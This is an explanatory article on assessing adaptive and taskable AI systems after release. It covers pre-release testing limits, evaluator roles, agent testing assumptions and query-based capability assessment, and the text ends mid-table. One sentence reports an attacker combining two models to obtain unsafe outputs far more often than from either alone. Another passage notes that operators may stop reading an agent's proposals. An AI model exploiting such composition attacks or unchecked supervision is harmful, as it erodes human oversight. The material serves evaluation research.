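# Assessing adaptive AI systems after design: users, third parties and continual testing

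## What makes an AI system adaptive, and who can assess it?

An adaptive AI system is one whose behaviour after release depends on new tasks, new surroundings, learning or updates. For example, the maker of a hospital delivery robot supplies a machine that can drive, open doors and carry a tray. The ward staff then give it errands, such as taking breakfast to room 12, fetching blood samples from the third floor or bringing an antibiotic to a patient who changed beds last night. No engineer wrote a program for any of these errands, so the robot's software computes a course of action for each one when somebody asks for it. Researchers use the term "taskable systems" for machines that work out how to do whatever task the user sets.

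Assessing such a system means finding out what it can do, how reliably it does it and what harm might follow. Manufacturers of ordinary products do most of this before sale, by testing or proof, against requirements they wrote themselves, which is called design-time assessment. With a taskable robot, other people decide much of what matters after sale, in buildings the maker has never seen. *Safety Beyond Verification* (Srivastava and Fainekos, 2024), a short paper, argues that assessment therefore has to continue after release and start from what a particular user wants done.

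### The task, the surroundings and the system itself

Three things can change once the robot is at work. The most obvious is the task. Staff who used the robot for clean linen might start sending medicines with it. The robot and the corridors are the same, but a delivery to the wrong room, which used to mean only misplaced linen, could now injure someone. Rules can also change while the errands stay the same. The hospital may keep sending medicines by robot but bar robots from the isolation ward. For this reason, AAIR Lab, the Arizona State University robotics group that hosts the website of a 2024 symposium on the subject, lists changes in requirements separately from changes in users' objectives.

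The surroundings change too. Builders close a corridor, or the hospital repaints its doors and a vision model that learned the old colour starts to miss them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a proposal for an international standard on AI testing. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) describes evaluation results as time-bound, partly because a changing environment can alter the statistics on which a model relies.

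Finally, the system may change, either because it keeps learning from its own experience or because its maker updates it. Srivastava and Fainekos give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which the company was updating in 2021 in cars already on the road. An owner who had learned what the old version could do had no easy way to tell whether the new one could still do it. Engineers use the word "drift" for a change over time in a system's behaviour or operating conditions.

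An assessor can mistake randomness for drift. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that AI outputs typically vary even when the input conditions are identical. A delivery robot may take the east lift on Monday and the west lift on Tuesday even though neither the robot nor the building has changed. A single odd delivery therefore proves little, and the assessor has to repeat the errand.

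A system that never learns and never receives an update keeps the code its maker tested, but it can still behave in ways the maker did not test. A planner, for example, is a program that takes in a description of the present situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. With ten possible actions and a plan of twelve steps, there are 10<sup>12</sup>, or a trillion, candidate sequences. Most are useless. Which ones work depends on the floor plan and the goal, and the planner receives both only after release. Srivastava and Fainekos explain that the code a designer can inspect at the design stage controls the computation, which then produces the instructions for motors and sensors on site. For this reason, the symposium's organisers count a system as adaptive if it can plan or learn.

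A pocket calculator also gives answers its designer has never seen, but nobody proposes to assess calculators continually, because the designer knows in advance what a right answer is for every input. The robot's designer can say in general that the robot should reach the goal it is given, but not what this ward would consider an acceptable way of getting there, or whether the software correctly inferred the goal a nurse had in mind from her hurried instruction.

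### Specification, verification and validation

A specification states what a system must or must not do. For a cruise control, "Keep a safe distance from the car in front" becomes a specification once engineers replace "safe" with a formula.

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is the right one. UC Irvine teaching slides that draw on a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm summarise them as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" A hospital robot whose specification limits its speed to one metre per second passes verification if it never goes faster. It may still fail validation because the ward needed a robot that gives way to a trolley carrying an emergency patient, and the specification didn't include that requirement.

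NIST takes its definitions from ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management, and adds that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the requirements of the organisation concerned. A software house can verify a program against a client's written specification without visiting the client, but it cannot validate the program that way. When the user of a taskable system chooses the task after purchase, some of the information needed for validation does not exist at release.

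A black box is a system whose outputs an assessor can observe but whose inner workings the assessor cannot inspect. The delivery robot is a black box to the ward staff, who see the tray arrive but have no access to the code. It is at most partly a black box to its maker, who can read the planner line by line but may be unable to explain individual outputs of a large learned model inside the vision system.

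A simulator is a program that imitates the system's surroundings, such as a virtual copy of the ward where the robot's software can drop a tray without hurting anyone. *User-Aligned Autonomous Capability Assessment of Black-Box AI Systems* (Verma and Srivastava, 2024) describes an assessment program that has the AI system carry out sequences of instructions in a simulator and answer questions about what happened. The results depend on how closely the simulator matches the real surroundings, so tests in a virtual ward with dry floors don't show how the robot would handle wet ones.

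A predicate is a statement about a situation that is true or false, such as "the arm is empty". Predicates let people describe what a machine does without mentioning joint angles or lines of code. Three predicates, such as "the arm is empty", "the door of room 12 is open" and "the robot is at the pharmacy", together distinguish 2<sup>3</sup>, or eight, situations, and twenty would distinguish more than a million. A user can combine predicates into a rule, such as "whenever the robot is charging, the arm is empty", and an assessor can then look for a situation that breaks it. This description is coarser than the simulator's, which tracks exact positions. Verma and Srivastava accept the loss of detail so that the user can read the report, and their approach does not require the AI system to represent the user's vocabulary.

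### Four kinds of assessor

The maker of the hospital robot knows more than anyone else about its code, training data and internal test results, but much less about the ward. Similarly, NIST observes that developers know their AI models in depth but are unlikely to learn how resellers, service providers and end users employ them. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, describes a group of evaluators it calls deployers, which includes model-makers such as OpenAI. These evaluators want to know whether a product is fit to launch, and their main concerns are commercial viability, customer satisfaction and competitive advantage. They also consider safety, pricing and brand reputation.

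The deploying organisation, here the hospital, knows its building, staff and accident record but rarely sees the code. NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, an appendix on who does what in the life of an AI system, lists tasks for this stage such as running pilots, checking that the system works with older equipment and making sure that its use is lawful. The hospital wants to know whether the robot can take over a particular job, while a developer or regulator wants to know whether it is safe to put into service at all. Burden and colleagues find that both kinds of assessment are called "capability evaluation", so a hospital manager who reads that a robot has passed one should ask which kind it was.

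The user is the nurse who sends the robot on its errand. She knows what the errand is for and would recognise a failure that no log records, such as a tray left out of reach of a patient with a broken hip. She usually lacks the technical knowledge to explain the failure, although NIST notes that end users range from AI experts to people using such technology for the first time. She is asking only whether the robot will do this job here without harm. In a private home, the user is also the deploying organisation and has no IT department to call on.

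Burden and colleagues sort evaluators into researchers, deployers and regulators, with no category for end users. Of the papers they surveyed, only four (about 3 per cent) measured what a system does for people in real use, while 57 per cent scored systems on standard test sets. They chose papers for variety rather than attempting a full count, so the percentages are rough, but sampling is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

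A third party is independent of those who build, sell or deploy the system. Others decide what it can see, which may be only the system's outputs or may include code and incident records. Third parties also have different aims. A regulator looks for assurance that the system is safe and legal, while an academic may simply want to understand it. The term is confusing because NIST also uses "third-party entities" for outside vendors and developers, so in NIST's usage the robot's maker is a third party to the hospital. A vendor judging its own product is not independent. NIST recommends a milder separation that is possible within a single firm, where the people who verify and validate a system are ideally not the people who test and evaluate it.

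These four do not cover everyone with a stake. A patient the robot passes in the corridor is also affected, though the patient gives it no instructions and signed no contract. NIST lists such affected individuals separately from end users, and assessors who start from the nurse's task can overlook them.

### Who assesses, and when

Who tests an AI system need not depend on when it is tested, though discussions of AI testing often pair the maker with tests before release and everyone else with later ones. NIST places testing and evaluation tasks at every stage, from planning tests during design to tracking incidents in operation. Rao and colleagues, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, list "who monitors?" and "when to monitor?" as separate open questions. All eight combinations make sense for the hospital robot.

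| Assessor | Before the robot enters service | While the robot is in service |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Tests braking and obstacle detection in its laboratory | Reviews fault logs and complaints from customers |
| Hospital | Tries the robot on an empty ward | Compares delivery errors from month to month |
| Nurse | Runs the medicine round in a simulator | Checks the first deliveries after an update |
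| Outside laboratory | Tests a prototype at the maker's invitation | Investigates a misdelivery |

The columns are not sharply separated. Rao and colleagues start the post-deployment period when a system enters at least partial working operation, so a pilot in which the robot carries real medicines on one ward belongs in the right-hand column. They also report that practitioners have not settled how to limit the burden that monitoring places on users. This is a serious difficulty for any scheme that relies on users, because a nurse who spends ten minutes checking the robot's plan could have carried the tray herself in that time.

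### Where the idea came from

Srivastava works at Arizona State University and Fainekos at Toyota's North American research division. Their paper combined AI planning with formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs mathematically. Both also helped to organise "User-Aligned Assessment of Adaptive AI Systems", a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held at Stanford University on 25–27 March 2024. *Call for Extended Abstracts for the AAAI Symposium on User-Driven AI Assessment* (Verma, 2024) invited symposium submissions on black-box systems, reassessment after updates and agents built from large language models, among other topics.

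The symposium took abstracts of one or two pages and issued no formal proceedings, so the main public record of the discussion is the summary by its organisers, Coates, Goswami and colleagues, in AAAI's magazine. They report that the talks repeatedly raised the difference between the objectives developers set in training and those of the people who later use the system, which may keep changing. Participants disagreed about whether one language model can usefully explain another, and some feared that the descriptions would sound fine but give the user no information.

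AAAI scheduled a tutorial, *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, for February 2025. The symposium then became a workshop at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Montreal, scheduled for the whole of 18 August 2025. The workshop announcement, *User-Aligned Assessment of Adaptive AI Systems*, repeats the 2024 aims almost word for word. In January 2026, Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, held a week-long seminar on the subject. It had 34 listed participants, most of them academics and a few from companies such as Nissan and Lockheed Martin. The seminar's programme, *User-Aligned Assessment of AI Systems*, still lists as an open research question when a non-expert user needs to assess an AI system at all.

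Srivastava, Fainekos, Pulkit Verma and Hazem Torfah are among the organisers of both the symposium and the workshop, so these meetings are weak evidence that the wider field has taken up the idea. Better evidence comes from people who reached similar proposals from different starting points. Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people work with software, watched users run into mismatches that depended on the particular job, and concluded that users should help to judge and adjust the systems they work with. AI auditors were concerned with accountability. They reasoned that a company has little reason to publicise its own product's failures, so outsiders should be able to look for them in the product as people use it.

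## Why can testing before release not settle whether a system is safe for a particular use?

The maker of a hospital robot can test it for a year and record no collisions and no dropped trays. The ward that buys the robot also needs to know whether it will bring a critical drug to the right room, and Srivastava and Fainekos argue that the maker's tests cannot answer that. Their argument has four premises:

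1. Whether a taskable system is safe depends on what its user wants done and on the place where it works.
2. Designers do not know those tasks and places in advance.
3. The system computes its behaviour only after release, so designers cannot inspect that behaviour at the design stage.
4. Verification and validation compare a system with requirements that its designers wrote.

The conclusion is that verification and validation before release cannot establish that the system is safe for one user's task in one user's building.

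Premise 3 matters even where premise 2 does not hold, because a designer with a complete list of the robot's errands still would not know how it would carry them out on the ward.

Srivastava and Fainekos worry that a hospital robot might take critical medication to the wrong room or fail to bring life-saving medication in an emergency. The designer can reduce wrong deliveries by having the robot check the room number, the bed and the patient's wristband. But each check takes time, which a patient may not have in an emergency. The acceptable delay depends on the drug and the patient, so the designer cannot set one limit for every customer.

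Owners of complicated machines usually get help with safety from repairers. A driver who feels strange vibrations when braking can go to a local garage, where a mechanic can find the fault because a car has a finite number of parts, does a specific job and resembles other cars. Srivastava and Fainekos claim that this kind of product support cannot scale to systems that each adapt to their own user. To find out whether its robot was safe for a new errand, a hospital would need engineers to verify and validate that particular robot for that errand, and the results would not easily carry over to another hospital's robot.

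They give no figures for the cost, and their claim is weaker for robots that do not learn. Those robots all run the same planner, so a fault that an engineer finds in one copy is present in every copy. The claim better fits a robot that has spent two years learning one ward's traffic.

They propose six lines of research:

- Working out safety requirements with the user. A ward might want the robot never to leave medicine unattended. The software would have to turn that wish into a precise requirement, plan around it and revise it when staff step in.
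- Assessing overall capability, meaning what the system can and cannot do and how that bears on the user's idea of safety and on regulation. The early work they cite does this by querying the system and recording its responses.
- Capturing the user's intent accurately. People give loose instructions, which software has to translate into a goal and a set of costs.
- Reconciling the computed behaviour with that intent. Almost all practical planners produce plans that are less than optimal, and users often don't know the machine's physical limits, so the robot may do something they did not expect.
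- Differential assessment, which avoids starting from scratch each time the task, the surroundings or the system changes.
- Monitoring requirements while the system is running, including requirements that come from the user.

### Does it follow that users should do the rest?

The four premises support a conclusion about what the maker cannot establish before release, but not about who should do the remaining assessment. Once the ward has chosen errands for the robot, the hospital's engineers, a regulator, an outside laboratory or the maker could assess it there. The nurse knows things that these people don't, but she could tell them.

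If sending product support engineers for every new errand costs too much, the assessment falls to whoever is already on the ward, with software to help. The case for having users assess the system therefore depends on cost as much as on knowledge. It also depends on software that a nurse can use without being an engineer, and in 2024 most of the six lines of research towards such software were still open.

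Premise 2 also needs qualifying, because designers know something about how people will use their products. A company that sells robots to hospitals knows that some of the robots will carry medicines. Srivastava and Fainekos thought of the wrong-room delivery without naming a particular ward. A designer can therefore write "deliver only to the room on the order" as a requirement and test the robot against it before sale. But the designer cannot know whether a particular ward updates its orders promptly when patients move, so a robot that meets the requirement may still deliver to the wrong patient.

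### Restricting uses and proving limits

A maker could avoid much of the problem by selling the robot for a short list of uses, such as carrying clean linen on floors the maker has mapped. Similarly, developers of automated vehicles already declare an "operational design domain" (the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed the vehicle) and then test against it.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) consider the same approach for AI that helps commanders direct their forces in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They suggest claiming only that a system is fit for a specified role and context. They point out that driving conditions are fairly easy to state in advance, whereas on a battlefield an adversary tries to create conditions outside those stated. A hospital is less hostile, but its staff improvise. If a nurse tucks a blood sample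 under the clean linen, the robot is outside its permitted use and may be unable to detect this. Restricting the robot's use also removes some of the flexibility for which the hospital bought a taskable robot.

Designers could also try to prove limits that hold for every possible task. Srivastava and Fainekos accept that this can be done for physical properties such as maximum speed and acceleration. They consider such proofs necessary but insufficient, because a robot can carry the wrong drug while moving at a safe speed.

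Designers can address more than speed, however. Richard and colleagues describe software that checks each proposed action against explicit rules and blocks any that break them. In one design, engineers formally verify the rules before release, so the software only needs to make a quick comparison for each action later. A hospital robot might have a rule that its drug drawer stays locked unless the wristband it scans matches the order. That rule would apply to every errand on every ward and would prevent many of the wrong deliveries in the 2024 example.

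I think this is the best of the replies, but it leaves out the emergency.

A robot that delivers drugs to patients could obey every prohibition by never leaving its charging station, but the patients would not get their drugs. Whether a drug arrives in time depends on lifts, doors and crowds that the designer has not seen.

### What 300 clean trials show

The maker could also run the robot through a large sample of errands and count the failures. Suppose it completes 300 errands without one. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.01. If the failure rate were any higher, the maker would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Statisticians therefore put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.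 When no trial fails, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, a shortcut called the rule of three.

A failure rate of one per cent may be too high for medicines. At that rate, a ward that sends the robot on 50 errands a day could have a failure every other day. To bring the limit down to one failure in 10,000 errands, the maker would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

More seriously, the limit applies only to errands drawn from the same distribution as the trials, meaning the same mix of tasks and conditions. Suppose one errand in 500 is an emergency and the robot fails every emergency. Even if the maker samples errands in the right proportions, the robot has about a 55 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, because the sample will often contain no emergency. If the maker leaves emergencies out, no number of extra trials will reveal the problem.

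Testers also have to recognise a failure when it happens. Saisubramanian (2024), in *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy*, gives the example of a household robot that cleans the floor well but sprays water on the power sockets. A tester who scores only the cleanliness of the floor would record every run as a success.

### How large is the gap in practice?

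A study in two German mines measured the difference between test conditions and later use. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained models to locate a person underground, without satellite navigation, from the way the rock distorts the magnetic field around a smartphone. In the main experiment, in an old silver mine, two people made eleven walks with three phones. The model chose among 95 classes, most of which combined a numbered marker with a walking direction.

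The researchers measured macro-averaged precision, which is 1 for a perfect model. For each class, they worked out what share of the model's choices of that class were correct, then averaged those shares over all the classes.

The researchers trained each of 112 model configurations in three ways. With a random split, which is common in this field, they mixed all the recordings together and held some back for testing. The median score was 0.992. It fell to 0.797 when the test recordings came from a phone not used in training, and to 0.532 when both the phone and the person were new. For the same configuration, the random split overstated precision by a median of 0.143 compared with the new-phone test and 0.413 compared with the test where both were new.

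The random split inflated the scores partly because the recordings overlapped. The model read the magnetic field in windows of up to 700 measurements, and at the most extreme setting, consecutive windows shared 699 of them. Random selection therefore put near-copies of the test data into the training data. The random split was also a poor way to choose a model, because among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on it, those with higher scores tended to do worse with a new phone or person.

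A careful maker could have avoided much of this error by keeping the data from one phone and one person out of training and testing on it before release, so the 0.413 is evidence of a poorly designed test more than of a limit to testing before release. With only two people in each mine, the data also can't show how much performance usually varies between people.

The researchers returned to the silver mine 34 months later with a phone that had not existed when they trained the models, a test no maker can run before release. For the most successful type of input, models that had earlier scored a median of 0.656 with a new person scored 0.422, counting only the 42 classes that could still be reached. Guessing would have scored about 0.024, so the models were still useful but much less precise. Some of the loss came from the test itself, because someone had removed the physical markers and the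 researchers had to reconstruct their positions. Platte and colleagues therefore treat 23 percentage points as the most that real change in the magnetic signals could explain.

Retraining added further uncertainty. The researchers trained one configuration 77 times on identical data, and 34 of the runs produced models that always chose the same class. A maker who tests one trained copy and ships another could miss such a failure. Platte and colleagues recommend at least 59 training runs before anyone claims a lower limit on performance. The chance that 59 runs all miss the worst 5 per cent of outcomes is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or just under 5 per cent. The worst of the 59 therefore gives a limit that 95 per cent of runs should exceed, with 95 per cent confidence.

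Hospitals had met a similar problem several years earlier. Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, sold a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the company had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. The problem therefore did not come from a small sample.

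In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, where sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of stays. They reported an area under the curve of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figure. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not, so random guessing would score 0.5.

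The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. A member of the Michigan team said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. But Epic had defined sepsis from billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not what matters to hospitals or patients. In the previous section's terms, the model could pass verification against Epic's definition and still fail validation in Michigan.

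Epic later produced a second version, which the 2021 figure does not describe. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, researchers tested version 2 on 227,091 inpatient encounters in four US health systems. The area under the curve was much better, between 0.82 and 0.92, but results varied considerably between institutions and staff received many false alerts. The researchers advised each hospital to validate the model locally.

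Even within one study, the result depended on what the researchers counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an area under the curve for version 2 of 0.86 per hospital stay, but 0.62 per prediction. Counted by prediction, there were roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A manager comparing products might look at the per-stay figure, but the per-prediction figure better reflects the experience of staff, who have to answer each alert.

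The mine models and the sepsis model are not taskable, because each does one job that its maker chose. These studies therefore support the part of the argument about surroundings but provide little evidence about users who invent new tasks. Letting users choose the task is unlikely to make performance easier to predict, but these studies did not measure that.

Better tests would narrow the gap between test conditions and actual use. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises evaluators to use a system the way its users will, with the same tools, filters and stored memory. A hospital that has already chosen a robot's errands can follow this advice before the robot starts work, but a maker with a thousand different customers cannot do so for all of them. The institute still considers monitoring after deployment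 essential.

### Which assumptions do AI agents strain?

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, usually using a language model with access to software tools and a memory. Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, and identified what each practice assumed about the system under test. They sorted the eight assumptions they found into four groups: specifiability, stability, composability and supervisability. They inferred from how agents work that these assumptions are under strain, but did not run tests to measure it. They used only public documents, so secret military programmes may have solved some of the problems.

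Specifiability means that testers can describe the system's possible behaviour, inputs and connections to other systems before they test it. They need this description because they cannot test every case. Instead, they divide the cases into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour and test a few from each.

Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving two military units. One is a maintenance unit that would move between support areas. The other protects the main force and would move an hour before that force goes into action. A tester might class both moves as "unit reassignment" and try only the harmless one. The agent also chooses which sources to consult while working, so the tester does not fully control its inputs. Somebody may also connect new tools after certification.

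Stability means that repeated trials come from the same process, old evidence remains valid until somebody declares a change, and the system's objective stays fixed. The rule of three depends on the first condition. An agent that remembers earlier trials is not the same system on trial 300 as it was on trial 1, and its trials may not be independent.

An agent's memory can also make test evidence out of date without any software update. In another of the imagined cases, an agent keeps track of nearby ships for a naval force. When one officer relieves another, the agent passes on its earlier inferences together with the observations and does not mark which is which. The version number is unchanged, so nothing prompts a new test. Objectives are also hard to check, because an agent may change its priorities after receiving new intelligence or after misreading the commander's intent, and the two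 can look identical from outside.

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reach a similar conclusion from 262 papers on agents, software assurance and related fields. They also find that researchers have paid little attention to whether test results stay valid over time, which is the main topic of 14 papers, compared with 105 mainly about behaviour. These counts don't measure the papers' quality, and a single reviewer screened the papers. Mirto and colleagues still regard conventional software tests as necessary, and want to extend them to whole sequences of actions in realistic conditions.

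Composability means that parts which work separately also behave predictably together. A planning agent might assign the planning of supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents. Each could return a sensible plan, but the plans might assume different timetables, and testing each agent alone would not reveal the conflict. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, although each model produced them less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone.

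Random variation can hide the result even in a test of the whole system. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs.

Supervisability means that a human operator understands what the system is doing and has the authority and time to stop it. This is hardest to achieve when agents work quickly. If an agent keeps proposing new assignments for military units, the number of proposals an officer must check depends on the agent's speed, not on how many officers are available. A high approval rate is then hard to interpret, because it may mean the proposals are good or the officer has stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject a proposal and why. They do not assess how far testing could show that supervision works, since that would require studying the operators as well as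 the software.

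## How can an assessor learn what a black-box system will do by querying it?

A hospital that cannot rely on the maker's tests of a robot can run its own. The staff cannot read the code, but they can put the robot in a chosen situation, give it a course of action and record what happens. Researchers call this a query. An assessor can use well-chosen queries to build a capability model, a readable description of what the system can do, under which conditions and with which results.

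Watching the robot at work takes less effort than querying it but is less informative. Suppose the lights are on whenever the robot collects a tray, and it has never dropped one. An assessor can't tell from the records whether the robot needs the light, and has to switch the lights off and send it for a tray to find out.

Language models also learn more from tests they choose themselves. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng (2025) had models work out hidden programs, formal languages and equations. The models did better when they could choose inputs and see the outputs than when they only received examples. Giving one model's chosen inputs to another showed that part of the gain came from choosing the inputs, not just from better data.

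### Inputs and candidate descriptions

Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Asking the Right Questions*, published a procedure for choosing queries called the Agent Interrogation Algorithm. It is meant for systems whose actions always have the same result in the same situation. An assessment program runs it, so the user does not have to invent any tests. The program needs three things:

- The user's predicates, such as "the package is at the depot", each with a small piece of code that works out from the simulator whether the statement is true.
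- The system's list of actions, such as "load a package onto a truck at a location". The list gives names and the kinds of object involved, but not when an action works or what it changes.
- A simulator in which the system can carry out instructions.

Verma (2024) concludes in a dissertation summary, *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems*, that an assessor can efficiently derive a readable model of a system just by querying it, without the system having to explain itself.

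The finished description lists each action's preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and its effects, which are the changes the action makes. For example, loading a package into a truck requires both to be at the same place. Afterwards, the package is in the truck and no longer at that place. Planning researchers call this format STRIPS, after a planner from 1971.

For each pair of an action and a predicate, the algorithm has two blanks to fill, one in the preconditions and one in the effects. In the preconditions, the predicate may have to be true, have to be false or not matter. In the effects, the action may make it true, make it false or leave it alone. That gives nine combinations, but an action that requires a predicate to be true cannot also make it true, and the same goes for false, so seven remain.

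Two actions and five statements make ten pairs, so there are 7<sup>10</sup>, or about 280 million, possible descriptions. An assessor who checked one every second would need almost nine years.

### Finding a query that separates two candidates

The algorithm avoids this by filling one blank at a time:

1. It starts with an empty description, in which no action has any preconditions or effects.
2. It picks a blank, such as whether the package must be at the depot before loading, and fills it in each of the three ways. This produces three candidates that are otherwise identical.
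3. It takes two of the candidates and looks for a distinguishing query, meaning one for which they predict different results.
4. It runs the query in the simulator and discards a candidate whose prediction was wrong.
5. It repeats this with the other pairs and then moves on to the next blank.

Discarding a candidate early saves a lot of work because it also discards every version made by filling its remaining blanks. Filling the next blank gives three versions, and filling the one after that gives nine.

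Step 3 is difficult because the number of possible action sequences is enormous. Verma and colleagues turn it into a planning problem. They give an ordinary planner an artificial world that contains two copies of everything, one for each candidate. Each action the planner chooses takes effect in both copies, but each copy follows its own candidate's rules. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a point where the copies differ, or where an action is possible in only one of them, and that sequence is the query.

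They prove that this planning problem has a solution exactly when a distinguishing query exists. If no query can distinguish two candidates, the candidates predict the same results in every case, and the algorithm keeps both.

### Loading the same package twice

Suppose a truck and a package are at a depot, and the query is to load the package twice. The delivery agent completes one step and stops, with the truck at the depot and the package in the truck.

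In two other candidates, loading puts the package in the truck, but only in candidate A does it also remove the package from the depot. Under A, the second of two loads must fail because no package is left at the depot, whereas under B both should work. The agent stopped after one load, so B is wrong.

A single load would have exposed B. The reply to a query includes the final situation as well as the number of steps completed, and "the package is at the depot" was already false after the first load.

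The reason the second load failed is less clear. Perhaps the agent can load a package only if it is at the depot, or only if it isn't already in the truck. The assessor can distinguish these explanations by leaving the package in another town, outside the truck. If loading fails there too, being in the truck cannot be the reason.

The algorithm discards candidates directly only after a query that the agent completes. If the agent stops partway, it may have done so for a reason that neither candidate includes, because early candidates lack most of their preconditions. For example, two candidates might disagree about whether loading puts the package in the truck, when the algorithm has not yet considered where the package must be. The planner may then propose loading a package that isn't in the right place. The agent can't do this, and its failure doesn't show which candidate is right.

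When this happens, the algorithm searches situations that it collected earlier, by having the agent act at random, for one in which the failed action works. It then adds the extra facts one at a time to see which matter. This identifies some of the missing preconditions, and the algorithm can return to the other blanks.

### How many queries does it take?

Verma and colleagues took ten standard test domains from the International Planning Competition, hid their true descriptions and had the algorithm recover them. The table shows four of the ten. The number of blanks is twice the number of predicates times the number of actions.

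| Domain | Predicates | Actions | Blanks | Queries | Average time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 | 18 milliseconds |
| Logistics (vehicles deliver packages) | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 | 24 milliseconds |
| Barman (a robot mixes drinks) | 83 | 17 | 2,822 | 357 | 19 milliseconds |
| Freecell (a card game) | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 | 2.24 seconds |

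Even Freecell took only about 20 minutes in total. In all ten domains, the algorithm used fewer queries than there were blanks, but it can need more. In two further tests, the simulator returned pictures, and the researchers wrote a classifier for each predicate to read them. The algorithm found the correct description in both tests. It needed an average of 201 queries for 210 blanks in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and 252 for only 40 blanks in Doors, a simpler puzzle.

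The researchers also compared it with FAMA, an earlier program that learns from recorded sequences of actions. They gave FAMA random sequences of three actions. FAMA sometimes reached a nearly correct description sooner, but its accuracy then rose and fell as more data arrived, so a user would not know when to stop. FAMA ran out of memory on Barman and Freecell. The two programs differ in more than how they get their data, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of choosing queries.

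Verma and colleagues prove that the Agent Interrogation Algorithm always finishes, so a user knows when to stop. They also prove that every description it returns makes the same predictions as the true description. The proof requires that the system's behaviour can be written in the STRIPS format using the user's predicates, and that the simulator's replies are correct.

### What if the same action can turn out differently?

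A real robot sometimes fails to grip a can that it gripped a minute ago. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extended the approach to such systems with Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation (QACE).

Their running example is a robot that serves in a café. One of its capabilities, pick-item, requires an empty arm, a charged battery, and the robot and the item to be at the same place. If these conditions hold, there are three possible outcomes:

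- With probability 0.7, the robot picks up the item.
- With probability 0.2, it loses its charge.
- With probability 0.1, nothing changes.

A fixed list of instructions makes a poor query for this robot. If the list is "pick up the can, go to the dishwasher, put the can in", the first step fails in three runs out of ten, and the remaining steps then no longer apply. QACE therefore uses a policy, which is a set of rules that depend on the situation. If the arm is empty and there is an item on the table, the robot should pick up the item. If it is holding an item away from the dishwasher, it should go to the dishwasher, and once there it should put the item in. If a grip fails, the robot tries again under the same policy, provided it still has charge.

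Each query consists of a starting situation, a policy, a condition for stopping, a maximum number of steps and a number of repeats. In the experiments, QACE ran each policy five times.

QACE first works out the preconditions and possible outcomes, without their probabilities. It does so by filling blanks and using a planner to find policies on which two candidates disagree, much as before. It then estimates the probabilities by counting. If the robot attempted pick-item 100 times and succeeded 70 times, the estimated probability of success is 0.7.

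Each capability appears in at least two queries per predicate, and QACE repeats each query five times. The café robot has five predicates, so it makes at least 50 attempts at each capability. With 50 independent attempts, an estimate of 0.7 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Rare outcomes are a bigger problem. If the robot crushed one in every 100 cans, there would be a 60 per cent chance of seeing no crushed can in 50 attempts, and the description would then omit the possibility. The outcomes that matter most to a hospital may be among the rarest, so it would need enough repeats to be likely to see them.

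Verma and colleagues prove that the estimated probabilities approach the true ones as the number of repeats grows without limit. This holds if the user's predicates are enough to describe the system's behaviour and all the outcomes look different in at least one starting situation. For example, "the arm becomes empty" and "nothing changes" look the same if the arm starts empty, so the assessor also needs a test that starts with the arm full.

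### The five test systems and the comparison with GLIB

The researchers tried QACE on five simulated systems.

| System | Predicates | Capabilities | Example of an uncertain outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café server robot | 5 | 4 | The robot may fail to pick up an item |
| Warehouse robot | 8 | 4 | Handling may destroy a delicate box |
| Driving agent | 4 | 2 | The vehicle may get a flat tyre |
| First responder robot | 13 | 10 | A victim's recovery depends partly on where treatment takes place |
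| Elevator control agent | 12 | 10 | A move between elevators on the same floor may fail |

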